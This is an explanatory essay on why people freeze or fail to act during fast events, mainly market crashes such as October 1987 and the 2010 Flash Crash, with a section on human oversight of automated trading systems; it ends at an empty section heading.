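# How people respond when events move too fast: freezing, market crashes and human oversight of automated systems

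## What it means to freeze when events move too fast

People who have to act within seconds or minutes sometimes do nothing. This happens to traders when prices collapse, to pilots when the autopilot disengages, and to staff who are supposed to step in when an automated system goes wrong. People use the word "freezing" for several different things, and a remedy that works for one can be useless for another.

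Suppose a trader works at an investment fund that holds a large block of shares, and the price starts to slide. Her instructions are to sell once the loss passes a set limit, which it does within a minute. She has the selling screen open, but she looks at it for three more minutes without selling anything while the price drops another four percent. When her manager asks what happened, she says that she froze.

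### Five explanations for doing nothing

She may have experienced defensive freezing, a brief bodily response to threat in which movement stops, the heart slows and attention sharpens. Roelofs (2017), in *Freeze for action*, describes it as a brake on the movement system: the muscles stay tense, and the animal or person is ready to move as soon as the brake comes off. Freezing is distinguished by a slower heartbeat and reduced body sway, which a heart monitor and a force-sensing platform can detect but a colleague across the room cannot. Two other kinds of stillness resemble it. Orienting is the turn of attention towards anything new, and unlike freezing, it wears off with repetition. Tonic immobility, or "playing dead", comes later in an attack, when fighting and fleeing no longer help, and leaves the animal unresponsive. Because defensive freezing is short and prepares the body for action,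 it calls for practice in getting from stillness to movement, and for equipment that does not require a response in the first second or two. Its short duration also makes it a poor explanation for three minutes of inaction at a screen.

Cognitive paralysis is a failure to choose or start an action although the person could move and has a reason to act. Leach (2011), in *Survival psychology*, gives the example of passengers on a burning airliner at Manchester airport in 1985, some of whom sat in their seats until the smoke reached them. The signs of paralysis are that the equipment works, the demands are few, there is a reason to act, and the person can give no reason for not acting, even afterwards. The diagnosis depends on ruling out other explanations, so an investigator who forgets to check them will find paralysis too often. Leach (2005), in *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency*, proposes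 preparation as the remedy. On this view, the part of the mind that plans new actions is too slow to work out a response during the emergency and is mainly useful for preparing one beforehand. A trader, for example, could rehearse a rule such as "sell half at the limit" until it takes no thought.

Memory is a bad guide to whether someone experienced defensive freezing or paralysis. Leach quotes a hostage who recalled staring at an armed hijacker for what felt like an age, but was probably about two seconds, and being too stunned to respond. The brief stillness fits defensive freezing well, but the memory of being unable to respond fits paralysis just as well.

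If the trader is watching sixty prices instead of one, she may be overloaded, meaning that decisions arrive faster than she can make them, so some are dropped or delayed. If each decision takes her ten seconds, she can make six a minute. If fifteen a minute arrive, at least nine of them go unanswered or join a queue, however calm she is. An overloaded person can be recognized because she stays busy, making some decisions while missing others, and she misses more as the rate of arrival rises. She needs fewer decisions, through more staff, better filtering or a slower feed. Rehearsal helps only as far as it shortens each decision.

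She may also have meant it. Deliberate withdrawal is a considered choice not to act, for example because the data may be wrong or the risk is too high. A price that drops four percent in three minutes could be an error, and selling into a panic can mean selling at the worst price of the day. The best sign is a reason that existed before anyone knew how things would turn out: a message to a colleague, a batch of cancelled orders, a line in the firm's rulebook. A reason that first appears in the interview afterwards is worth less, because "I decided to wait" sounds better than "I couldn't think". (It can go the other way too. "I froze" may be a kinder description of a bad decision.)

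If the choice was sound, it needs no remedy. If other people depend on her staying in the market, the remedy has to change what staying costs her, and training her to keep calm will do little. The crash of October 1987 shows how hard this can be. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed six specialists, the New York Stock Exchange members with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular stocks, for its *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988). They called it suicidal to go on buying when everyone in the market wanted to sell. All six said that more capital, the obvious way to make staying cheaper, would not have changed their actions significantly.

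Finally, she may have tried to sell and failed. A person is unable to act when she has decided what to do but cannot do it because the phone line is dead, the order system has stalled or the exchange has stopped trading. Failed attempts leave a trail of unanswered calls and rejected orders, so this is the easiest of the five to establish if anyone kept the records. The remedy is to engineer spare capacity and backup channels. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the same crash, listed clogged order systems and jammed communications among the things that stopped trading. Traders complained to the Los Angeles Times, in *Many Investors Angry at Brokers After Stock Crash*, that tens of thousands of transactions went through hours late or not at all because brokers did not pick up the phone, though the dealers' own association said that it had not been that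 bad.

One of those unanswered calls can fit three of the explanations. The caller was unable to act. The call was to a market maker, a trader or firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Market makers told GAO that they did not have enough staff to answer every call, which is overload. Their accusers said that they let the phones ring to avoid buying in a falling market, which is deliberate withdrawal. GAO found it difficult, if not impossible, to determine which was true. Market makers had at least a motive to ignore calls, because they could leave the market in a stock at any time, but leaving without an accepted excuse brought an automatic two-day ban from that stock, while ignoring the phone did not. Counts of answered calls might have helped, because an overloaded firm would still answer about as many as it could, while a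 firm avoiding calls would answer fewer.

In ordinary reports, the word "froze" covers all five explanations. *Freezing During Sexual Assault and Harassment* (Hopper, 2018), which concerns a very different setting, notes that the word seems simple because it conveys what the person did not do, but that what people mean by it is not always clear. It therefore matters which explanation a study of freezing measured, and the researchers' instruments usually limit this. A heart monitor can detect defensive freezing but provides little information about a person's reasons. A trading record shows that orders stopped, which is compatible with all five explanations. Interviews do capture reasons, but only afterwards, and from people with an interest in how they look. The explanations can also follow one another within a minute, as when a person's body freezes for two seconds and a queue builds up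 that they then cannot clear.

### The opposite failure

People who don't freeze can still respond badly. Alongside paralysis, Leach lists hyperactivity and perseveration, which means repeating a response after it has stopped working. An article in The Psychologist on behaviour under threat mentions people who injured themselves by running into doors, and others who correctly put on gas masks but suffocated because they had not opened the filters.

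The trader can also act too hastily. She can sell everything at any price in the first ten seconds. Or she can send an order, get no confirmation because the system is slow, and keep resending it until she has sold three times what she owns. This makes remedies harder to find, since pressure to act quickly, from a louder alarm or a stricter boss, may cure some inaction by producing more haste.

### Orders, liquidity and halts

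An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A market order goes through at whatever price is available when it arrives. A limit order sets the worst price the customer will take, so it may never go through. The choice between them matters little in a calm market, but in a crash a market order can go through at a terrible price, while a limit order to sell can leave its owner holding the shares as the price keeps falling.

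How bad a crash gets depends on liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Market makers supply a good deal of it. *Market Maker*, an explanatory page from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes them as standing ready to trade regularly and continuously at a public price. They lose money if the price keeps falling while they hold what they have just bought. When enough of them stop buying out of caution, even a sale of ordinary size runs out of buyers, and the seller takes a loss. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms described an "illusion of liquidity" that existed before the 1987 crash. There were enough buyers for normal selling, but nowhere near enough when everyone sold together.

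Some traders in today's markets are programs. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs trade very often, in fractions of a second, and rarely hold anything for long. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, treats high-frequency trading as a subset of automated trading. A program's owners can switch it off or write in advance the conditions under which it stops. Both are deliberate withdrawals, not bodily reactions like a slowed heart rate, but from outside they look just like a trader who has frozen.

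A trading halt, or circuit breaker, is a pause in trading triggered by a rule, usually after a large price move. According to the SEC, trading across the US stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if it falls 13 percent, but only if the fall happens before 3:25 in the afternoon. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. Single stocks have a quicker rule, which sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

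The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended trading halts partly as a "time-out" in which people could evaluate what was happening and panic could subside. That should help with overload and perhaps paralysis. But a halt also prevents everyone from acting while it lasts, and the Task Force acknowledged the complaint that it can lock investors in.

### The time budget

A halt adds time. The useful measure here is the time budget, which runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the moment when acting no longer prevents the harm. In that time, a person must notice the sign, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. The response must then take effect in the system, which can be the longest step on a congested exchange.

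Under that definition, the time available to respond depends on which sign counts as "usable". In testimony about the sudden market fall of May 2010, CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchange, described a drop of 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds. The exchange's safety program then paused trading for five seconds, and after the reopening the price rose by more than 40 points. If the first usable sign was the start of that drop, anyone hoping to prevent it had half a second at most. But if the slide in prices before the drop was already a usable sign, there was far more time, and a person who did nothing missed a real opportunity. Two analysts can therefore disagree about whether human intervention was possible in the same event because they start counting from different points.

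When the time available is shorter than the fastest possible human response, we can't infer anything about a person from their failure to act. Their inaction is best treated as overload, even though they had only one decision to make. Doing nothing can also turn out well. Because prices rebounded, a trader who did nothing during those seconds did better than one who sold at the bottom.

### In the loop and on the loop

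Suppose the fund now has a program do the selling and keeps the trader as a safeguard. She could be a human in the loop, who must approve each action before the system takes it, or a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. By their test, she is in the loop if the process can produce no decision without her input, and on the loop if it produces decisions anyway but she could have prevented or changed them.

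When a person freezes, this difference largely determines what happens. If she is in the loop, her inaction stops the program, and the fund keeps its falling shares. If she is on the loop, the program keeps selling, even if it has malfunctioned and should have stopped an hour ago. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether stopping or continuing does more damage, and in a market crash that can change within minutes.

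A program that waits for a person to press "approve" can look nearly identical on a screen to one that gives them ten seconds to press "veto" and then goes ahead. As Baum and Laux point out, a well-known scale of automation puts these on neighbouring levels, even though the person's role is different in kind. The ten seconds are also a time budget, but one that a designer chose. Some systems act too fast for a veto. People can influence a car's emergency brake, for example, only in advance, by adjusting how sensitive it is.

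Approval also has a weakness, because an overloaded approver can clear the queue by approving everything. She doesn't look frozen, and the work gets done. But Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate that opens routinely supplies no oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene.

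Freezing is hard to identify when a supervisor on the loop is right to leave the system alone, because the system would do the same thing if she were paralysed. A log of normal operation cannot distinguish an attentive supervisor, who would intervene after a fault, from one who would freeze.

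## What traders and investors said about market crashes

The crash of October 1987 is a good case for studying how people freeze, because journalists, government investigators and an economist all asked those involved what they had done. On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of 1929. Prices had dropped on each of the three previous trading days, and some of Monday's selling came from institutions that used "portfolio insurance", a formula under which they sold more as prices fell. On Tuesday the Dow gained 197 points in the first hour, lost them all by shortly after noon, and finished the day up 102 points.

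### The trader who refused

Edward Thorp, who ran the investment firm Princeton Newport Partners, gave the clearest account of a trader freezing. It appears in *The Crash of ’87, From the Wall Street Players Who Lived It*, a 2017 Bloomberg Markets oral history with fifteen speakers.

Thorp was at lunch with his wife on Monday when he heard that the market was down 18 percent. She thought maybe he should go back to the office, but he finished his meal, since there was nothing he could do. At home afterwards he thought about the strange gap between S&P 500 futures, which were trading at 185 to 190, and the index itself, which stood at 220. An index future is a contract whose value depends on where a share index stands on a later date, so its price normally stays close to the index. Someone who bought the futures and sold the stocks would profit when the two prices came back together, whether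 the market rose or fell.

On Tuesday Thorp told his head trader to buy $5 million of the futures and to sell stocks short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. About $5 million of stocks was the best match, but Thorp ordered $10 million because he expected only half of the sales to go through. He recalled that the head trader was "frozen with fear" and at first refused. The firm then completed two rounds of the plan, with about half of the short sales going through. It ended up with about $9 million of futures against $10 million of stocks sold short, and a locked-in profit of $1 million.

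Thorp's account describes cognitive paralysis, in which the trader had clear instructions and could have followed them but was too afraid. Refusing was also a decision, though, and there was a decent case for it. Three firms that used this kind of strategy told GAO that it could not be done successfully on October 19 or 20. Some leading stocks were not trading, many of the prices on the screens were wrong, and an exchange rule prevented short sales in falling stocks. A firm that bought the futures but could not sell the stocks would have been left with a large bet that a collapsing market would rise. So the trader may have been prudent as well as frightened. The oral history does not include the trader's side, and Thorp doesn't say how long the refusal lasted. If he read the trader correctly, fear delayed the trades but did not prevent them.

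It may also matter that Thorp had an evening away from the market to work out his plan, while the trader had to judge it during the turmoil. That would fit Leach's view that people should plan before an emergency.

### Staring at a screen

At the SEC, staff followed Monday's fall on a screen that showed only the last two digits of the point loss, so falls of 108, 208 and 308 points all appeared as 08. Other systems gave them the right figure, but Harvey (2007) recalls in *The Fog of Battle* that he and his colleagues stared at this one "almost hypnotized by the velocity of the descent", like a pilot watching the altimeter in a steep dive.

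Unlike a pilot in a dive, who has controls to pull, the SEC's staff had no trades to make. Harvey was a junior attorney whose job that day was to find out how the markets were holding up, which he and his colleagues did through dozens of phone calls. They then worked late that night and many nights afterward. The staring sounds like captured attention in people who had little else to do at that moment, and it doesn't seem to have stopped them from doing anything.

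Harvey writes that many of the staff were somewhat numb on Monday and most afraid around midday on Tuesday, when stocks had stopped trading and they heard that the New York Stock Exchange might close. Jim Chanos, a fund manager, told Bloomberg that he also found Tuesday and Wednesday scarier than Monday, because he suspected that brokers were insolvent. At least for these two, the thought that the market might stop working was more frightening than the biggest fall in prices.

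Feeling detached did not always stop people from acting. Harley Bassman, a mortgage trader at Merrill Lynch, told Bloomberg that he watched stocks fall in what seemed like an out-of-body experience. When bonds soared on Tuesday, he ran to another desk to make a trade, and the price moved another full point before he got there. He kept trading and made a year's worth of profit in one day.

### Too many orders, and none at all

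Michael Lewis, then a young bond salesman, walked down to the share-trading floor at Salomon Brothers on Monday and found people screaming and "going absolutely crazy". Most of the traders Harvey interviewed for the SEC's investigation admitted that they had been improvising desperately to limit their losses (or increase their gains) in whatever they were trading. Some had sent sell orders early in the day, received no confirmation, and sent them again as the four o'clock close approached. They later discovered that all of the orders had gone through. These traders often didn't know whether the prices on their screens were right, but they believed they had to keep trading to survive.

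Some of the same traders had sold too little the week before. Under their computer models, they should have sold futures as prices fell from Wednesday to Friday, but they overrode the models. Steep falls had usually ended in a rebound, and they did not want to buy everything back at higher prices. Prices did not rebound, so on Monday they had to catch up. When they could not sell enough futures, they sold stocks too, which drove prices down further. Harvey doesn't think this explains the crash by itself. But the traders had chosen to hold back, with days to think and a sensible reason, and the delay still added to the rush to sell.

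Other people did nothing because they had no choice, and two of them were glad of it. Chanos, who had flown to Dallas that morning, had bet on falling prices and now wanted to close out his bets by buying shares, at a time when the market badly needed buyers. He could not get through. "So basically I sat on my hands", he told Bloomberg, and this turned out to be right. At Bankers Trust, a fire drill emptied the bond-trading floor at 10 or 11 in the morning, which Allan Rogers said "saved us a fortune". He and his traders had wanted to sell a large holding of government bonds. They stood outside impatiently, with no mobile phones and no idea what was happening, and did not manage to sell the bonds until around three in the afternoon.

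The traders on Eric Rosenfeld's desk at Salomon Brothers failed to act because they had not noticed that they had a decision to make, which is not one of the five explanations for doing nothing. At noon on Monday Rosenfeld ordered steaks for everyone to mark the occasion. He came to regard this as a serious mistake, because they were eating when they should have been working out what the fall in stocks meant for bonds. Over the next two days the group lost its profit for the year. On Wednesday morning their boss, John Meriwether, went through every position with them, and they dropped the weakest trades and concentrated on the best. The following year was their most profitable ever, which Rosenfeld credits largely to the trades of that week.

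### Dealers who could not be reached

GAO could not tell why market makers' phones had gone unanswered. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms reported that some market makers had stopped doing their job "merely by not answering their telephones", while others were willing to trade but had more calls than they could take. The Task Force could not establish how many belonged in each group. One market maker told GAO that his lines were quiet on Monday afternoon, so not all of them were overloaded.

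Better records exist for an automated system that filled small orders in Nasdaq stocks, which dealers traded by phone and computer rather than on an exchange floor. Dealers could choose whether to take part. According to the Task Force, four of the 50 largest firms stayed out of the system throughout Monday and 18 did so on Tuesday. A firm that left had to accept orders of only 100 shares at its quoted price, down from 1,000. One dealer told GAO that he decided before the market opened on Monday to leave, because staying would have exposed him to enormous losses. He may well have been afraid after the previous week, but he was not reacting to Monday's trading, so this is a fairly clear case of deliberate withdrawal.

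When dealers left, orders that the system would have handled had to go by phone. Many dealers would take only small orders, so a broker with 1,000 shares to sell had to make several calls. The automated systems also shut off in any stock where the dealers' quotes contradicted each other. For the 50 leading Nasdaq stocks, these shutdowns made the systems unusable 43 percent of the time on Monday and 53 percent on Tuesday. The dealers' choice to leave therefore overloaded others and left some customers unable to trade. State regulators ran a hotline for investors after the crash, and 29 percent of the specific complaints were about orders that brokers had filled late, at a different price or not at all.

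The specialists on the New York Stock Exchange behaved in very different ways. As a group they bought $486 million of stock on Monday and sold more than $450 million on Tuesday. In the 31 stocks the Task Force studied in detail, specialists worked against the market's swings in 18 on Monday, added to the swings in eight, and took only limited positions in five. On Tuesday the figures were 12, 12 and seven. Taking limited positions, the response closest to freezing, was the least common on both days. Some specialists may have run out of money to buy with, and the Task Force thought others had chosen not to spend theirs on what must have looked like a hopeless effort.

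Large investors also gave GAO reasons for stopping. One firm with a portfolio insurance program quit trading on Monday because futures looked mispriced relative to stocks and it could not tell which price was correct. Another cut its share trading heavily, and its representatives thought any fund manager who entered such a market was derelict in their duties. A third investor could not find out what stocks were selling for, which he called disorienting. The first two sound like considered choices, while the third is closer to overload.

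In Chicago, where traders shouted their orders in open pits, frightened people mostly left. Blair Hull, who ran a market-making firm there, told Bloomberg that the crash was the only time he had seen market makers "scared to death". He said the number of people in the pits doubled in an ordinary panic, but later that week it was half the normal level. Officials of the Chicago futures exchange instead told GAO that traders with little capital were avoiding risks they could not afford. On Tuesday, Hull went into an unfamiliar pit and bought 150 index futures when he was the only buyer. That morning he had told his staff to send somebody to the library to look up the history of trading halts, an order he said everybody smartly ignored.

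### Shiller's survey

All of these people were professionals with a story to tell. Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, tried to reach a much wider group while their memories were fresh. Shiller (1987), in *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, describes four mailings. The first went out on the morning of October 19 to 125 people with high incomes who owned shares, and asked about the previous week's falls. When the crash overtook it, Shiller sent the same people a new version at about the time the market closed. Questionnaires to 2,000 wealthy individual investors and 1,000 professional investment managers followed, all of them by that Friday. He got 991 replies out of 3,250, a response rate of 32.8 percent after leaving out the letters that never reached anyone. The two large mailings produced these results:

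| | Individual investors | Institutional investors |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 605 | 284 |
| People they talked to about the market on October 19 (average) | 7.4 | 19.7 |
| Times they checked prices that day (average) | 3.2 | 35.0 |
| Had symptoms of anxiety that day | 20.3% | 43.1% |
| Thought they had caught fear from other people, October 14–19 | 23.0% | 40.2% |
| Changed their holdings on October 19 | 5.2% | 31.1% |

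The symptoms on Shiller's list were difficulty concentrating, sweaty palms, tightness in the chest, irritability and a rapid pulse. He summed up the pattern as a lot of talk and anxiety and little action. The survey provides very little support for the idea that thousands of investors sat at home with their hearts pounding, unable to pick up the phone.

Whether 5.2 percent is a small number depends on how many people trade on an ordinary day. Shiller had no survey of an ordinary day, but his questionnaire allows a rough estimate. Individual investors said they normally made 9.8 trades a year. Over about 250 trading days, that means at most 4 percent of them would trade on a typical day, and fewer if some made several trades at once. The 5.2 percent who traded on October 19 therefore suggests that individuals were slightly more active than usual. The same calculation doesn't work for institutions,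 which averaged 284 trades a year, because a few very busy firms could account for most of those trades.

Anxiety does not seem to have stopped many people from trading, because those who did not trade were no more anxious than those who did. Among institutions, 45.8 percent of that day's buyers and 44.4 percent of its sellers had symptoms, which implies that about 42 percent of those who did neither had them too. Individuals who sold were more anxious than other individuals, at 30.8 percent, but there were only about 13 of them. Fear could still have paralysed a small group, since their answers would barely affect the averages.

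Many investors also had no reason to act. Someone saving for retirement in twenty years can have sweaty palms during a crash and still sensibly do nothing. One person wrote that he or she had talked to a broker the Thursday before and "decided to stay calm", so this inaction was planned four days in advance. The most promising sign of a gap between belief and action is that 29.2 percent of individuals thought at some point that day that they knew when prices would rebound, but only 2.9 percent bought. Those who didn't buy may have lacked money or confidence, or been unable to reach a broker. Shiller did not ask whether people had wanted to trade but failed to.

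His survey would have missed most short freezes anyway, because it asked about the day as a whole. Thorp's head trader, who first refused and then traded, would have counted as active. Also, only a third of the people surveyed chose to reply, and they described their own symptoms days later. One institutional investor wrote that in a free fall it was impossible to make proper investment decisions, which could describe overload or paralysis. But the same investor reported abandoning a long-term strategy that day, so this was not a simple case of doing nothing.

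### Accounts from 2010 to 2026

First-hand accounts of more recent falls are mostly short quotations that reporters collected at the time. After the Flash Crash, the sudden fall of May 2010, a hedge fund manager posted a video of his trading floor, which Barr shared in *A trader's-eye view of the meltdown* (2010). In April 2025, share prices dropped more than 10 percent in three days after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world. Richard McDonald, a former Credit Suisse trader working from his laptop in London, raced to understand which companies the tariffs would hurt most, and then sold. "My mind was sprinting", he said in the BBC's *Investors facing tariff turmoil* (2025). Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager in St Louis, told the BBC that his firm was "on hold". He owned a lot of Apple shares and would not change that while he had no clue what the tariff rate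 would be the following week.

This is good evidence of deliberate withdrawal, because Ellerbroek gave his reason before he could know the outcome. *'You had to be brave'*, Griffin's retrospective on the year's trading, opens with Ellerbroek barely sleeping on the night of the announcement. Both accounts can be true, but anyone who knew only about the sleepless night and the unchanged Apple shares might have concluded that he froze.

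A few days later, on April 7, a false headline said that Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs. According to NDTV's *This Is Madness* (2025), American shares gained more than $2.5 trillion in seven minutes, and the whole rise and fall took 15. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of a New York brokerage, heard the news from his screaming head trader and didn't believe it. He was right, but he then watched prices soar. An investor who spent 15 minutes checking the story would have seemed too slow while prices rose, but wise to have waited once they fell.

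On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent as investors turned against companies tied to AI. Ahmed, Sen and colleagues, in *Phones 'explode' on Wall Street as 'steamroller' shows up*, describe a rush of small investors and hedge funds selling and others buying protection against further losses. Phones rang constantly, as they had in 1987, when many callers were trying to trade. This time callers wanted someone to explain what was going on.

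Nobody freezes in these recent accounts, but that is weak evidence that nobody did. Reporters on deadline quote people who answer the phone and have something to say, and they often return to the same people. Peter Tuchman, a floor trader who called the false headline of April 2025 "madness", appears again in Asianet Newsable's *‘Einstein Of Wall Street’ On NYSE Trading Floor Says ‘Fear Is Back’*, about a fall in February 2026. Conditions may also have been easier than in 1987. IFR's *Traders predict more volatility after markets pass tariff test* (2025) reports that senior traders at an industry meeting in May 2025 thought markets had stayed remarkably orderly the month before.

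### Winners, and other people's fear

Most of the people willing to share their memories for the oral history of the 1987 crash saw themselves as winners, as its editors acknowledged. The editors also listed casualties, including a specialist firm that sold itself to Merrill Lynch at 4 a.m. on Tuesday, but nobody from that firm is among the speakers. A trader who froze and lost a fortune has less reason to talk to a journalist thirty years later, and may have left the business long before.

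None of the fifteen speakers says that they froze, but they see it in others, sometimes on thin evidence. David Shields, who was on the New York Stock Exchange's board, thought that Alan Greenspan, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, was "a bit of a deer in the headlights". He based this on a story that Greenspan got off a plane on Monday, heard that the market had finished "five oh eight", and was relieved because he thought it had fallen 5.08 points rather than 508. But misunderstanding the news is different from freezing, and by about nine the next morning Greenspan had publicly promised to support the financial system.

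Knowing the outcome also changes how people tell their stories. Chanos says he sat on his hands, which sounds like self-control, but he had tried to trade and could not get through by phone. If prices had jumped that afternoon, he would probably say that not getting through had ruined him.

Thorp's account is still reasonable evidence that fear can stop a professional trader from carrying out an order, at least for a while. None of these witnesses could tell how often this happens, because they had no way to count the traders who faced a similar decision that week, including those who were just as afraid but traded anyway.

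## What trading records show about fast declines

Trading records include people who never speak to journalists, and nobody can embellish the records afterwards. But they record actions, so they are hard to use for studying people who did nothing.

Researchers know more about the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 than about any other fast decline. The main reconstruction is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a long edited summary of the report.

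### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, an electronically traded future on the S&P 500. Investors were already nervous about European debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

| Time (p.m., New York) | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
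| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7% in 15 seconds, which brings the drop since 2:41 to more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safety program pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the drop |

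The mutual fund company was protecting itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This created a feedback loop, because when other traders traded contracts among themselves faster, volume rose and the program sold faster. The company had made a sale at least this large once in the previous 12 months. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On May 6 the same number took about 20 minutes. A person could in principle have stopped the program at any point, but a record of its trades can't show whether anyone considered it.

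High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the last 15 seconds before the pause they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but their holdings grew by only about 200 because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the mutual fund's program still had about 40,000 to sell.

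*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how the exchange's safety program pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would push the E-mini more than six index points up or down. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through until an auction set a new starting price. Some of the selling pressure eased, and more buyers appeared.

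Five seconds is long enough for a program to recalculate or for a person with a hand on the keyboard to cancel an order, but hardly long enough for anyone to work out why the market has fallen. The initial turnaround therefore probably had little to do with people reconsidering their decisions. The mutual fund's program sold more contracts after the pause, while prices were rising, than before it, so the recovery didn't depend on the fund stopping. With only one crash and one pause, it is hard to know what prices would have done without the pause.

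A market can run short of buyers while they are unusually active, so a shortage does not always mean that buyers have simply frozen. In the 13 minutes up to the pause, investors who were adding to their holdings bought about 50,000 contracts net, roughly ten times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. But investors who were selling sold more than 80,000, about 15 times as many as usual.

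### After the programs paused

From about 2:45 the trouble moved to individual stocks, where people's decisions played a larger part. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares used programs that paused automatically when prices moved beyond a set threshold. Staff then had to decide whether to switch them back on. They told investigators they had considered whether the prices were real or a data error, how the fall had affected the firm's profits and risk limits, and whether its systems could handle the volume. They also worried that exchanges would later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm with a purchase but no matching sale, or the reverse. Because so many prices were falling at once, some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

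Some firms then offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they covered only some of their usual securities. Dealers who normally filled many small investors' orders themselves started sending most of them to the exchanges, which added to the competition for the few buyers left. Dealers had similarly left Nasdaq's automated system in 1987.

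Some shares soon had no serious buyers. Market makers had to display prices even when they didn't want to trade, so they (or the exchanges on their behalf) displayed absurd ones. Some trades went through at prices as low as a penny a share or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40. But more than 98 percent of the shares that changed hands did so within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

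Most of the firms' behaviour looks like deliberate withdrawal. The automatic pauses are the clearest case, because the firms had chosen the thresholds in advance. The staff who kept the programs switched off also gave sensible reasons, but they did so in interviews after the crash, so those reasons may not reflect their thinking at the time.

The manual traders come closest to overload. If a trader can just keep up with 50 stocks on a normal day, and each order still takes her the same time, a tenfold rise in volume leaves her able to cover about five. Her response is also partly deliberate withdrawal, because she chooses which five to cover. That choice is sensible, since trying to cover all 50 would have led to late and missed orders in all of them.

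Traders being unable to act seems to have mattered less in this crash than in 1987. Nobody could trade the E-mini for five seconds, and some firms doubted that their systems would keep working, but the investigators did not think that delays in market data were the main cause.

Cognitive paralysis would have been very hard to detect. Whether a manager spent four minutes checking data or staring at a screen, the records would show only that the firm stopped trading at 2:46 and came back at 2:50. The investigators left a similar question open about the E-mini, writing that potential buyers had been "either unable or unwilling" to buy enough. The timing counts against defensive freezing as the main explanation, since that lasts seconds. Firms came back as they finished checking their data and systems, and by about 3:00 most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

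### Who changed their behaviour

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of May 3 to 6, including the account on each side. It covered more than 15,000 accounts. Nobody in this market has to register as a market maker, so they sorted the accounts by behaviour, looking for those that bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and the typical deviation of its minute-by-minute holdings from that position could be no more than 0.5 percent of volume.

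The study labeled the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. A Market Maker in this sense had no duty to stay in the market, and the label does not show whether a person or a program was trading. The study based the labels only on the three days before the crash, so an account kept its label even if it behaved unusually on May 6.

On a typical day before the crash, about 15 High Frequency Traders accounted for 34 percent of trading volume and 189 Market Makers for 10 percent. On May 6 those shares fell to 29 and 9 percent, but total volume more than doubled, so each group traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual over the whole day. Some of the Market Makers did not trade at all.

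Kirilenko and colleagues then estimated how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ βᵢ·Δp(t−i) + ε(t)

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, Δy is the change in that number over one second, and Δp is the change in price. The sum runs over the current second and the 20 before it, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. The βs describe how the group's trading relates to price changes. A negative β for the current second, for example, means the group tends to buy in the same second as the price falls. On the three ordinary days, Market Makers did this, while High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose.

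During the fall on May 6, the High Frequency Traders hardly changed how they traded. Only one term in their equation was significantly different, and a joint test found no significant change overall. The Market Makers, roughly speaking, responded later than usual. Their trades became less closely tied to price falls in the same second and more closely tied to falls in the seconds before.

Hesitation would produce a delay like this, but so would calm people who had started to wait for a bigger discount before buying. The data can't distinguish the two, partly because they contain only completed trades. They would show no trades for either a trader who cancelled all her orders at 2:44 or one who kept trying to buy but never succeeded.

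The Market Makers also bought contracts early in the fall, held them through the steepest part, and sold only after the pause. They could have held on because they froze or because they expected prices to rebound, which prices later did.

The High Frequency Traders' steadiness wasn't necessarily helpful. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price was dropping further. They never held large positions for long, and they didn't change that on May 6, when the market was badly short of traders willing to hold more.

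### A limit on risk

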